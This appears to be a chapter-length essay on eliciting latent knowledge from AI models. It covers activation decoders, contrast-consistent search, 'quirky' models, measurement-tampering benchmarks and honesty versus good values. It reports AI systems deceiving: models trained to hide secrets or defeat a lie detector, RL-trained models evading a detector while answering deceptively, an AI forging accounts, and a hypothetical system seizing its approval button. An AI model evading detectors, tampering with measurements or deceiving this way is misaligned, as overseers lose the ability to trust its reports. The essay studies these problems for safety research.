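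*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes three parts of the usual training data. The first is a set of conversations in which the decoder answers questions about activations. The second is a set of yes-or-no classification tasks. The third needs no human labels, because the decoder predicts the words that came before or after the activations it receives. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding more varied tasks consistently improved performance, and that even narrowly trained decoders often generalised well.

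A decoder is much larger than a probe. One with eight billion parameters at 16 bits takes up 16 gigabytes, but most of those parameters hold general knowledge of language and the world. If the decoder begins as a copy of the model it reads, only the changes made in training count towards the translation's length given the predictor. Suppose these changes are stored as 100 million numbers at 16 bits each. The table compares the resulting length with those of the other translations in this section, all computed from round figures.

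| Translation | What it covers | Stored size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, 4,096 dimensions | One yes-or-no property | 4 kilobytes |
| Direction in AlphaZero | One chess concept | 16 kilobytes |
| Projection from a vision network to a language model | Whatever the language model can use from a picture | 4.2 megabytes |
| Changes that turn a model into a decoder | Open-ended questions about activations | 200 megabytes |

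Two hundred megabytes is 8,000 times the length of the pointer argument's list, but only a ten-thousandth the size of a predictor with a trillion parameters. The translation's true length could be far below the size of either the probe or the decoder, since nobody trained them to be as short as possible. Much of what the decoder learned, such as how to handle an unfamiliar kind of input, may also have nothing to do with translation.

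A more serious problem is that the decoder might answer well without translating anything. Activations usually contain enough information to reconstruct much of the text the model was reading. A decoder can recover that text and then answer from it, as any well-informed reader would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this *text inversion* and gives it as a reason decoders are hard to evaluate. Training decoders to predict nearby words may encourage text inversion, since that task rewards recovering the text.

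A decoder that inverts text resembles the human simulator, but it works from words instead of video. If the model has read "the camera shows the diamond on its pedestal" and has inferred that the camera is playing a recording, such a decoder will answer that the diamond is safe. On ordinary questions, where the text supports the right answer, it will score the same as a translator.

In the Taboo example, a decoder could recover the hint "it has leaves" from the conversation and guess "tree". A better test would use the decoder before any hint appears, when the text can't reveal the word because the model learned it in training. An experimenter can also give the text alone to an ordinary language model and count only the decoder's improvement over that model's answers. For example, if the secret word is one of 16, identifying it takes four bits. If the text narrows the choice to two words,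 it supplies three of those bits, and only the last can be credited to reading what the model knew.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to reduce the problem with better conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, a stronger signal from the activations, and text the model wrote itself. It reports progress but predicts that a better task for the unlabelled part of training would bring the largest gains. Decoders' success is weak evidence that they translate activations until they reliably outperform a reader of the same text.

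### What a model can put into words

A decoder is trained from outside a model to put its activations into words, but some of the model's representations may already be in a form that the model could put into words itself. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that people can describe a plan to go shopping but have no access to the brain circuits that adjust their posture. Wes Gurnee and colleagues argue in the underlying study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), that language models have a similar division.

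Their tool is the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when you slightly change each input. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. If increasing some pattern of activity generally makes the model more likely to write "recording" later, the lens associates the pattern with that word, even when the model is not about to write it. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations the lens picks out the *J-space*. They argue that the J-space is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most of the model's processing happens outside it.

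Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the J-space as a reportable part of the activity in a band of intermediate layers. They are neuroscientists who work on the theory the study is named after, and they discussed the results with one of its authors while the work was in progress. The translation question doesn't depend on whether the comparison with consciousness holds.

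The result supports the short-translation view for part of the model. A lens can be a large table, but computing it requires only the model and a collection of text, with no human labels for what each activation means. Given the model, the program that produces the lens could therefore be very short. The lens also relies on the effects of activations rather than on correlations alone, so it comes closer to meeting the requirement that a belief should influence what the system does.

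But, as with written reasoning, the words a model is disposed to write don't always describe what it has inferred. The lens could return "safe" because the model is predicting what the SmartVault's owner will say. The lens associates activity with words, but it doesn't show whether the model believes them, attributes them to someone else, or is only considering them.

If any of a model's processing needs a long translation, it is the larger part that lies outside the J-space. A model might work out a deception in terms it can verbalise, especially if doing so takes several steps of reasoning. But a predictor that had learned the relevant pattern well could account for the tampering automatically, the way a person keeps their balance. The lens would then show no word for the tampering, even though the predicted video depended on it.

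## Which reporter training produces in practice

Researchers have been running experiments on language models since 2022 to find out which of the two reporters training produces when both fit the data. The length of the translation and the impossibility theorems do not determine the answer.

These experiments ask about things people understand, such as sums, capital cities and the tone of film reviews, because the researchers have to know the right answers to score a reporter. The models mostly learned these concepts from human text. A good result is therefore evidence that a method can select an honest reporter when one is easy to find, but not that the translation stays short when a model's concepts are unfamiliar to us.

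### Looking for truth without labels

The human simulator does well in training because people write the labels, so one idea is to do without labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which looks for a direction in a model's activations that behaves as truth should. It works in four steps:

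1. Write out each yes-or-no question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Give both statements to the language model and record its activations for each.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that gives each statement a probability of being true, choosing its weights to make a certain loss as small as possible.

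If the probe gives the "Yes" statement probability p⁺ and the "No" statement probability p⁻, the loss for that pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero. The table shows this calculation for the two statements about cats.

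| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although the probe in the last row labels "cats are mammals" as false. The method finds a direction but doesn't determine which end of it means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both options and reported the more accurate one. In practice, choosing between them would take a few questions with known answers.

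*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested six models on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of the questions, a probe trained without labels on the models' activations was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7 per cent, so the unlabelled method missed a good deal of what the activations contained.

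In another test, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy stayed at about 83 per cent. The model may have encoded the right answers and still copied the bad examples, or the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since correctly answered examples affected the models in much the same way. Burns and colleagues didn't test any model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

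### How many features behave like truth

A probe that obeys the laws of probability might be tracking someone else's beliefs rather than the model's. In a companion essay, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), Burns gives reasons to hope that the approach could still recover the beliefs of superhuman systems. One is that few features in a model are likely to behave like truth. If there are only eight, developers could list them and would need just three bits of outside information to pick out the model's own belief.

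*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the loss doesn't limit how many properties can satisfy it. For any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, has zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero. A linear probe can't express every such property, and the proof doesn't show that training would find one. Which property the probe finds in practice depends on which features stand out in the activations.

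Farquhar and colleagues therefore added features that would stand out. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes then classified the reviews no better than chance, and many of them perfectly detected which word had been added.

In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes learned to report Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. This looks like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the answer.

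A third experiment avoids that problem because Alice never states an opinion on the text in question. Earlier examples in the prompt show her identifying topics correctly, except that she always gives the wrong answer for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. The contrast-consistent probes differed only in their random starting weights, yet almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer, although the activations also visibly split according to Alice's opinion.

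Other critics reached similar conclusions. Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that consistency can't guarantee that a probe has found truth, and found that the method sometimes picked up features unrelated to truth. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger objected that readers had concluded more than the experiments supported. He built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy, so the method doesn't single out one probe even among the good ones. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the statements, but nothing ensures that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

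Farquhar and colleagues also reject the claim that truth-like features are few, because a model predicting internet text benefits from tracking the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. This is plausible, but having many such features doesn't defeat Burns's argument, since twenty bits are enough to tell a million candidates apart. People can supply many of those bits with easy questions. For example, a feature that tracks what flat-earthers believe will give the wrong answer about the shape of the earth.

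The human simulator, which reports what the owner would believe, also passes every test she can set. One bit of information would be enough to choose between it and the direct translator, but her labels can't provide that bit.

All the concepts in this debate are human. The models had learned to represent a review's tone, so no long translation was necessary, but the method could still return the wrong feature.

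### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

The Alice experiments changed only the prompt. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) instead trained models to give outputs that can differ from what they internally represent as true. It fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of twelve question sets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contains the name Bob. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only when its first digit is one too high, so he marks "23 + 48 = 81" as true and "23 + 48 = 71" as false.

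The most important test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and applies it to the hardest quarter in Bob's. On the training questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model will output, so a probe could learn to track either one. Its behaviour on Bob's questions shows which one it learned.

Mallen and colleagues score a probe by the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's own answers scored an average of 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. These two scores serve as the floor and the ceiling. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

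| Probe | Training examples | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Difference between average true and false activations | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 69% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions | 15% |

The last row shows that the unsupervised method did much worse when it also trained on hard questions. This is a setback, because the appeal of doing without labels is that a method can train on those questions. More encouragingly, the contrast-consistent probes rarely switched to matching Bob's answers. A probe that did well on Alice's questions usually did well on Bob's too. The probes trained with labels were more accurate on average but less predictable.

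Where a probe reads the network also matters. The early layers carry little signal about the answer. In the middle layers, probes mostly kept tracking the truth when Bob's name appeared, but in later layers they sometimes tracked Bob's answers instead. The table's figures come from the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on Alice's questions as it does at its best layer. This rule needs no labels from Bob's contexts, but Mallen and colleagues proposed it partly because they had seen that middle layers generalised better. Somebody probing an unfamiliar kind of model wouldn't know whether the rule would work.

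They also tried flagging Bob's answers as anomalies, without determining which answers were true. They fitted a detector to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average score of up to 0.95. The detector seems to have picked up at least some of the difference in how the model answered, not just the difference in name, because it was nearly perfect on sets where the two characters' answers differed and noticeably worse where they didn't.

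This is the most encouraging result for honest reporters among the early experiments. When a probe could learn either the truth or the model's output, it often learned the truth, even on questions harder than any it had trained on. But the models had learned arithmetic and geography in their original training, and the researchers added Bob's mistakes afterwards through a small change to the weights. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best probe's share fell from 76 to 69 per cent (averaged over slightly fewer models). The truth might be harder for a probe to find in a system that had learned from the start to please its evaluators. Every question was also about something with an ordinary human name, so the probes did not have to deal with a large mismatch between the model's concepts and human ones.

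### A diamond in a Python list

In the SmartVault, a reporter could report what the camera will show instead of what is true. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four sets of examples with this structure. One is a miniature SmartVault written in Python. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and three measurements then check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond.

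In one example, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector has already replaced the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements come out as if the diamond were still there. Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, the measurements look the same, but the diamond is still in the list.

The training data consist of 5,000 trusted examples, built from simple actions that never fool all the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted examples, which include 8,000 real positives and 2,000 fake ones. These positives are not labeled as real or fake. The researchers first train a small language model to predict the measurements, then try to turn it into a detector that ranks real positives above fake ones.

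The obvious method is to train a probe on the trusted examples and hope it learns about the diamond rather than the measurements. Roger and colleagues compared this with several alternatives:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* uses examples where the measurements disagree, since something must have interfered with at least one of them. It trains a probe to recognise these, then looks for the same signs in examples where all the measurements are positive.
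- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes from the activations the direction that predicts the measurements, and trains a probe on what remains.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* leaves some of the untrusted examples out of part of the training, so that the model has less reason to connect signs of tampering with its overall prediction.

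All four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond examples. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the techniques perform nearly as well as a probe trained on the true labels.

The results on the other three sets were weaker. One consists of stories in which an AI system has to make a profit and sometimes forges the accounts instead. Probing for evidence of tampering worked best on these stories but was far from perfect. The obvious method did worse than chance because what the probe had learned from the trusted stories led it to rank fake successes above real ones. In the set closest to everyday programming, where a function may pass its tests and still be wrong, no technique got much closer than the baselines to the true-label probe's performance.

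These benchmarks are a harder test than the quirky models because the model is trained to predict the rival, the measurements, and so must have a direction for them, while its direction for the diamond is a by-product. That may be why the results are less encouraging. The best idea also depends on tampering that sometimes partly fails and leaves the measurements in disagreement, which a careful robber would avoid. The concepts are again familiar. A probe trained on the true labels could find the diamond easily, so the difficulty in these benchmarks came from selecting the right probe and not from the length of the translation.

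### Secrets and detectors since 2025

More recent work studies models that withhold what they know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gives advice that fits a user of a particular sex. Neither its instructions nor its training data state the user's sex, so it had to infer it from 500 examples of suitable advice. When asked directly for the user's sex, it replies that it doesn't have that information.

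The researchers then gave a second, smaller language model various kinds of evidence and had it guess the secret. Tools that read the first model's activations consistently improved the guesses. But in every setting the most successful methods used only text, by putting the first model in situations where its training to keep the secret applied less strongly. So the model kept the secret only in certain kinds of conversation and would state it in plain English in others. This is encouraging, but it depends on the model already having words for the secret, as these models did for a secret word or a user's sex. If a predictor had inferred tampering in variables that it never connected with language, changing the conversation would not reveal it.

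*MechELK* (2026) combines several of the tools for reading activations. It locates features that seem to carry the relevant knowledge, tests whether they have the right causal effects, and then strengthens them so that the knowledge reaches the output. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of the cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. Testing for causal effects improves on checking consistency alone. However, a model that answers wrongly may not know the answer, so the figure depends on how one establishes that the model had the knowledge.

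*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the same model to reveal what the first one doesn't, whereas activation decoders read a model from outside. One reason to expect this to help is earlier evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models can. But a second persona trained on people's judgments could still be a human simulator.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a way to read knowledge that a model won't reveal, and then a model trained specifically to defeat that method. It therefore recommends using the method as one signal in an audit, alongside other checks. The same caution applies to all methods of this type, and to the suggestion that feedback should depend on a system's internals as well as its answers. If developers reward a system for satisfying a probe, the system may become honest, or its activations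 may change so that the probe no longer detects its dishonesty.

Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested this choice in 2025, using a grader that scored deceptive answers higher unless a lie detector flagged them. Under one reinforcement-learning method, some models learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85 per cent of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. A different training method, which learns from a fixed set of answers and so gives the model less chance to discover evasions, kept deception below 25 per cent for realistic detectors. Ordinary details of training can therefore affect which reporter results, even when the model's concepts are entirely human.

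### Rewarding honest answers from imperfect graders

Probes don't change the model's own answers. Developers would rather have a system that answers honestly when asked, but the people or programs that grade its answers won't always know the truth.

A 2023 experiment by OpenAI researchers, including Burns, gave some grounds for optimism. They trained strong language models on labels from much weaker ones, and the students corrected some of their teachers' mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* interprets this to mean that a student may ignore errors when the intended concept is already prominent in its representations, because the concept then fits the labels more simply than the errors do. Extra unlabelled training on the subject beforehand also made the students more accurate, which supports this interpretation. But the students still copied some errors, and systematic errors are the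 most likely to survive because a simple rule can predict them.

In late 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its main answer with a "confession" listing any instructions it had broken or shortcuts it had taken. A grader rewarded the confession only for its honesty, and admitting a fault didn't reduce the reward for the main answer. The model often admitted faults that its answer had concealed, and training improved this modestly. The researchers hoped that telling the truth would take less effort than inventing a consistent cover story. This resembles the hope that translation is simpler than imitation, but the case is a favourable one because the model was describing its own conduct in words it had often used for such conduct before.

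*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) tries to make use of bad grading instead of correcting it. Each training prompt describes the evaluator, including its faults. After training, developers describe an ideal evaluator that was absent from training, and hope that the model's behaviour generalises to the new description. The paper tests this in two small experiments.

In the first, a language model with eight billion parameters trained on political writing from four partisan viewpoints, with each text labelled by viewpoint. The researchers then asked it to write under the label "unbiased". Another language model judged 64.8 per cent of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent after the same training without labels. Mismatched labels gave 49.4 per cent, so the extra text alone didn't cause the improvement. But the original model scored 82.0 per cent before this training.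 The labels undid a little under half of the damage from the partisan data, and didn't add any honesty that the model lacked at the start. The judge was also closely related to the model that wrote the training texts, which may have affected the scores.

The second experiment is closer to the two-reporter problem. A user adds two one-digit numbers and asks the model to check the answer. If the answer is wrong, the model earns 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* measures how much the evaluator likes agreement. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the label expressed it as a percentage of 1.5. At the end, the researchers set the label to zero to represent an evaluator who gives no credit for false agreement.

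| Training | Wrongly agreed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| With mismatched labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| With correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The last row averages nine runs with widely different results. Six learned to follow the label, and the other three remained as likely to agree as the original model.

The reward scheme makes the improvement less surprising. Correcting the user earns more reward than agreeing whenever *s* is below 1, which is true of about half of the training prompts, those with labels under 67 per cent. So the training data contained many evaluators who favoured the truth, and the label of zero continued a trend in that data. The SmartVault's owner has no such examples for hidden tampering.

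The second row, without labels, shows more about what happens when honesty has no advantage. A model that can't see *s* earns 1 point on average for agreeing with a wrong sum, the same as for correcting it. When the sum is right, an honest model and one that always agrees both say so and earn the same. The two policies therefore earned equal average rewards, and the model ended training almost exactly where it started, agreeing too often. This is only one small model on one trivial task, but it suggests that when rewards are tied, the outcome may depend mainly on how the model behaved before training.

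The paper also acknowledges that its method might fail, because a model could treat the description of an ideal evaluator as a fiction and keep answering for the evaluators it has actually encountered. The SmartVault would add a further ambiguity. If the label describes an evaluator who can see everything in the room, the reporter could either state what the predictor has inferred about the diamond or simulate a person with many more cameras, whom a plan could still fool. Both readings give the same answer for one-digit sums, so the experiment can't show which one the model learned.

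## What the translation implies for comparing honesty with good values

A fair comparison of honesty with good values has to count everything a developer would need to specify. "Say what you believe" is shorter than any list of human values, but an honest system also needs a translation of its world model into human concepts, and a system with good values probably needs one too.

### Adding up the two totals

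An honest reporter needs the rule (answer each question with the predictor's best guess), the translation, and a *selector*, which is whatever makes training produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator.

A system with good values has to find the things people care about among the predictor's variables before it can judge which outcome is better. So it needs a translation too, along with an *evaluation* that ranks outcomes described in human terms. To keep the comparison fair, suppose it also needs a rule ("choose the plan with the best expected outcome") and a selector, and that these are as long as the ones honesty needs.

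All the numbers in the table are invented. The rule takes 1,000 bits and the selector 10,000. There are 10,000 concepts, which take 1,000 bits each to translate from scratch and 20 bits each if the predictor already has a variable for them. The evaluation takes 1,000,000 bits, or 50 if pointing to one that the predictor already contains is enough.

| What is given | Translation | Evaluation | Honesty, total | Good values, total |
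|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,011,000 | 11,011,000 |
| The translation | 0 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 1,011,000 |
| A predictor that already represents human values | 200,000 | 50 | 211,000 | 211,050 |

In every row, the gap between the two totals is the length of the evaluation, because everything else cancels. The translation's length doesn't affect which target is shorter, but it does affect how much the difference matters. With nothing given, honesty takes a million fewer bits than good values, but that is still over 90 per cent as many. With the translation given, good values take about 92 times as many bits as honesty. In the last row, the gap is only 50 bits, and the choice of programming language could easily reverse it.

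These totals assume, perhaps wrongly, that honesty and good values need the same translation. If the owner wants honest answers about only 50 plain concepts, translating them from scratch takes 50,000 bits, and honesty's total falls to 61,000. Good values would still take 11,011,000 bits, since a good evaluation has to cover most of what people care about. This is the strongest argument that honesty is compact, but it depends on honest answers about a narrow set of concepts being enough.

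The assumption could also fail in the other direction, though that seems unlikely. If the predictor computed how good an outcome is directly from its own variables, a system could use the result without translating anything into English, and good values would be shorter than honesty. But to predict people, a predictor has to model how they judge situations, and that model takes their beliefs about what is happening as input. Applying it to what is really happening means replacing those beliefs with the predictor's own inferences in human terms, which again requires the translation.

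### Why the evaluation might be long

*Complexity of value* is the idea that human values have no short specification. Arbital's *Complexity of value* states this in terms of description length: if a system had to do the right thing without learning anything more from people, its goals would need to contain a large amount of information.

The entry starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These don't seem to reduce to one another. A system that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom if that was all it could do. With more power, it would get more happiness from a vast number of brains set permanently to maximum pleasure.

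An imaginary conversation in the same entry shows how the bits add up, with each correction adding something that the earlier ones didn't imply. A user asks a system for worthwhile happiness, and it proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more explanation, a person living in a simulation. The user then has to explain that relationships should be real, and what makes a relationship good.

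The failure of past attempts to reduce human values to one principle, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure, is evidence that no clever principle will compress them. Arbital argues for the same conclusion on the grounds that very few strings of 1,000 bytes have a much shorter description. That is weak evidence, because a typical string is random, whereas human values were produced by evolution and culture, either of which could have left a pattern. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that most of our values are implicit, meaning that we rely on them in decisions without being aware of it. If so, people couldn't write their values down even if a fairly short description existed.

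It is also unclear what the comparison would measure. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on "preferences" instead. A record of which of two answers people prefer may be much shorter than a specification of what they value.

Arbital contrasts values with finding out the truth, which has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped people to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes, and the same abilities later let them work out general relativity. A system trained on many factual questions should similarly do well on new ones, whereas a system trained on a few moral problems may fail on the next. This favours honesty less than it seems to, because the simple core helps the predictor form accurate beliefs about the diamond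 but doesn't help the reporter put them into English. That translation also depends on how people happen to use words, which could be as irregular as what they value.

A further part of the thesis is that value is *fragile*. A system with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value instead of 95 per cent, for example because the missing bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result. Honesty seems less fragile while nobody is searching for plans that score well on the reporter's answers, since a reporter that lacks 5 per cent of its vocabulary can still answer most questions. Once a system does search for such plans, honest answers become fragile in much the same way as values. If the reporter can't distinguish a diamond from a good fake, a powerful search will find the plans that use fakes.

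### Pointing at values

The table's last row assumes that a predictor already contains something close to a usable evaluation. Matthew Barnett defended a similar idea in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He recalled that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had treated specifying human values as a serious difficulty in its own right, and he thinks language models such as GPT-4 have made real progress on it.

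He asks us to suppose we have a function that takes any state of the world and reliably returns how good it is, in a form people can inspect and use. The function may be very complicated inside, but "make this function's output as high as possible" is a short instruction. The complexity of human values would then no longer be much of an obstacle to giving a system the right goal.

Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that complexity of value concerns how much has to end up inside the system as its goal, and that a perfect judge outside the system doesn't reduce that amount. The judge also has to exist physically. If it is a person pressing a button, a system that investigates what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or seize the button. Barnett expects developers to avoid this, because judging an action tends to be easier than coming up with it and they can use tools without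 goals of their own to help them judge.

The SmartVault's owner is such a judge, and she is easy to fool. So although Barnett seems right that a capable predictor makes a short pointer to the evaluation possible, a short pointer can still pick out the wrong thing. "What people would approve of" and "what is good for them" may both have short pointers, and the two agree wherever people understand what is going on. The selector has to pick between them, and the table's figure of 10,000 bits for that is only a guess.

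The older objection to Barnett is that a system can know what people value without caring about it. In his summary of the objection in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, pointing a system in any chosen direction is about 99 per cent of the problem, and choosing the right values is the remaining 1 per cent. Barnett accepts that knowing and caring are different, and claims only that specifying the values turned out to be easier than many people expected.

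The objection applies to honesty as well. A predictor can infer that the diamond is gone, and contain everything needed to put this into English, while its reporter says that the diamond is safe. But it may be easier to get a system to report what it knows than to care about the values it understands. Good values have to guide everything a system does, while a reporter only has to connect some variables to words, and developers can build it as a separate part with no goals of its own. This removes one reason for lying, but a reporter without goals can still give false answers, as the human simulator does. If the system that answers the questions is also an agent with goals, it may have its own reasons to deceive.

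### Learning preferences from behaviour

One could also try to find the evaluation by inferring what people want from what they do. But people make mistakes, so an observer has to infer their wants and their mistakes together. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to separate the two.

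They describe a person's behaviour as a *policy* π, which gives an action for every situation. A *reward function* R assigns a number to every action in every situation, and a *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π.

Suppose a man smokes every evening and throws the packet away every morning. Four pairs explain this equally well.

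| What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| To smoke every evening and throw the packet away every morning | He always does what he wants |
| Not to smoke in the evening, and to keep the packet in the morning | He always does the opposite of what he wants |
| Nothing | He would act this way whatever he wanted |
| To be healthy | He tries to give up, and weakens in the evening |

Most people would choose the last explanation, but a simplicity prior probably wouldn't. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that explains the behaviour can be much shorter than the policy itself. The first three pairs are easy to build from the policy. For example, the first gives a reward of 1 for whatever the man actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In symbols,

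K(p₁, R₁) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour, where (p₁, R₁) is the first pair and c is a small constant in any reasonable programming language.

We can't even distinguish a reward function from its negative by choosing the simpler explanation. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. So if the man wants health and is weak-willed, we can explain his behavior equally well, and almost as simply, by saying that he wants to be ill and acts exactly like a weak-willed person who wants health.

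The argument up to this point is a proof, given a reasonable language. Mindermann and Armstrong then argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to imply the size of every bias. In one experiment, people were willing to pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to reproduce these details as mistakes of a certain size, while the first pair treats them as what people want. Judgments about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and sometimes with the order of the questions, so a sensible pair has to include choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. To illustrate with invented numbers, the policy might take 1,000,000 bits, the first pair 1,000,100 and the sensible pair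 1,200,000.

More observation wouldn't help, because the result already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Any reward function fits the behaviour if you choose a suitable planner. Whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some of these reward functions.

The first pair closely resembles the human simulator, because it treats everything the man does as what he wants, just as the simulator treats everything the owner would say as the right answer. Both reproduce people's mistakes perfectly, and people's behaviour alone gives no reason to reject either. But the SmartVault's developers, unlike the observer, can look inside the predictor and test what its variables do. Scientists can look inside a brain too, but it is much less clear what they could find there to show whether giving in to a cigarette is a mistake or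 a preference.

The missing information may be short in both cases. Mindermann and Armstrong call for simple "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational or which wants are more likely. They think people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. One such assumption might be that an action someone consistently regrets was a mistake. It takes one line to state, but no amount of observed behaviour could establish it without some similar assumption. Likewise, the one bit that separates the direct translator from the human simulator has to come from outside the owner's labels.

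### Values inside plain answers

Some questions that sound factual already contain values, although the comparison so far has placed values entirely in the evaluation. Suppose a system talks a patient into an operation. Whether she signed the form is a plain fact, but whether she *consented* also depends on how much pressure is too much, and reasonable people disagree about that. "Is anyone being harmed?" and "Is the building safe?" similarly depend on which injuries count and what level of risk is acceptable.

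An honest reporter that answers such questions must include part of the evaluation in its translation. If this part takes 300,000 of the hypothetical million bits, the gap between honesty and good values shrinks to 700,000 bits. The reporter could avoid the extra bits by reporting only facts, such as "she signed after eleven hours of persuasion", but then the owner has to draw the conclusion herself.

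After ARC's report, researchers debated whether even "diamond" is free of values. Some imagined an *automated ontology identifier*, which takes a predictor and a set of easy cases that people have labelled, and returns a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", and it correctly says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. You could add the new cases to the easy set and run the identifier again. If you could always repeat this step, they argued, the process would stop only when the reporter answered every case correctly, including cases so strange that people would have to decide what their words should mean. People make such decisions partly based on what they care about. But nobody had labelled anything as good or bad, so the researchers asked where the information about values had come from.

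Their example is a surgical robot that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy, but it starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. If the robot does the same to a diamond, the owner has no reason to mind. Moving or rotating the dog is also harmless. To know which changes to the dog or the diamond matter, a system seems to need to know what we want from each.

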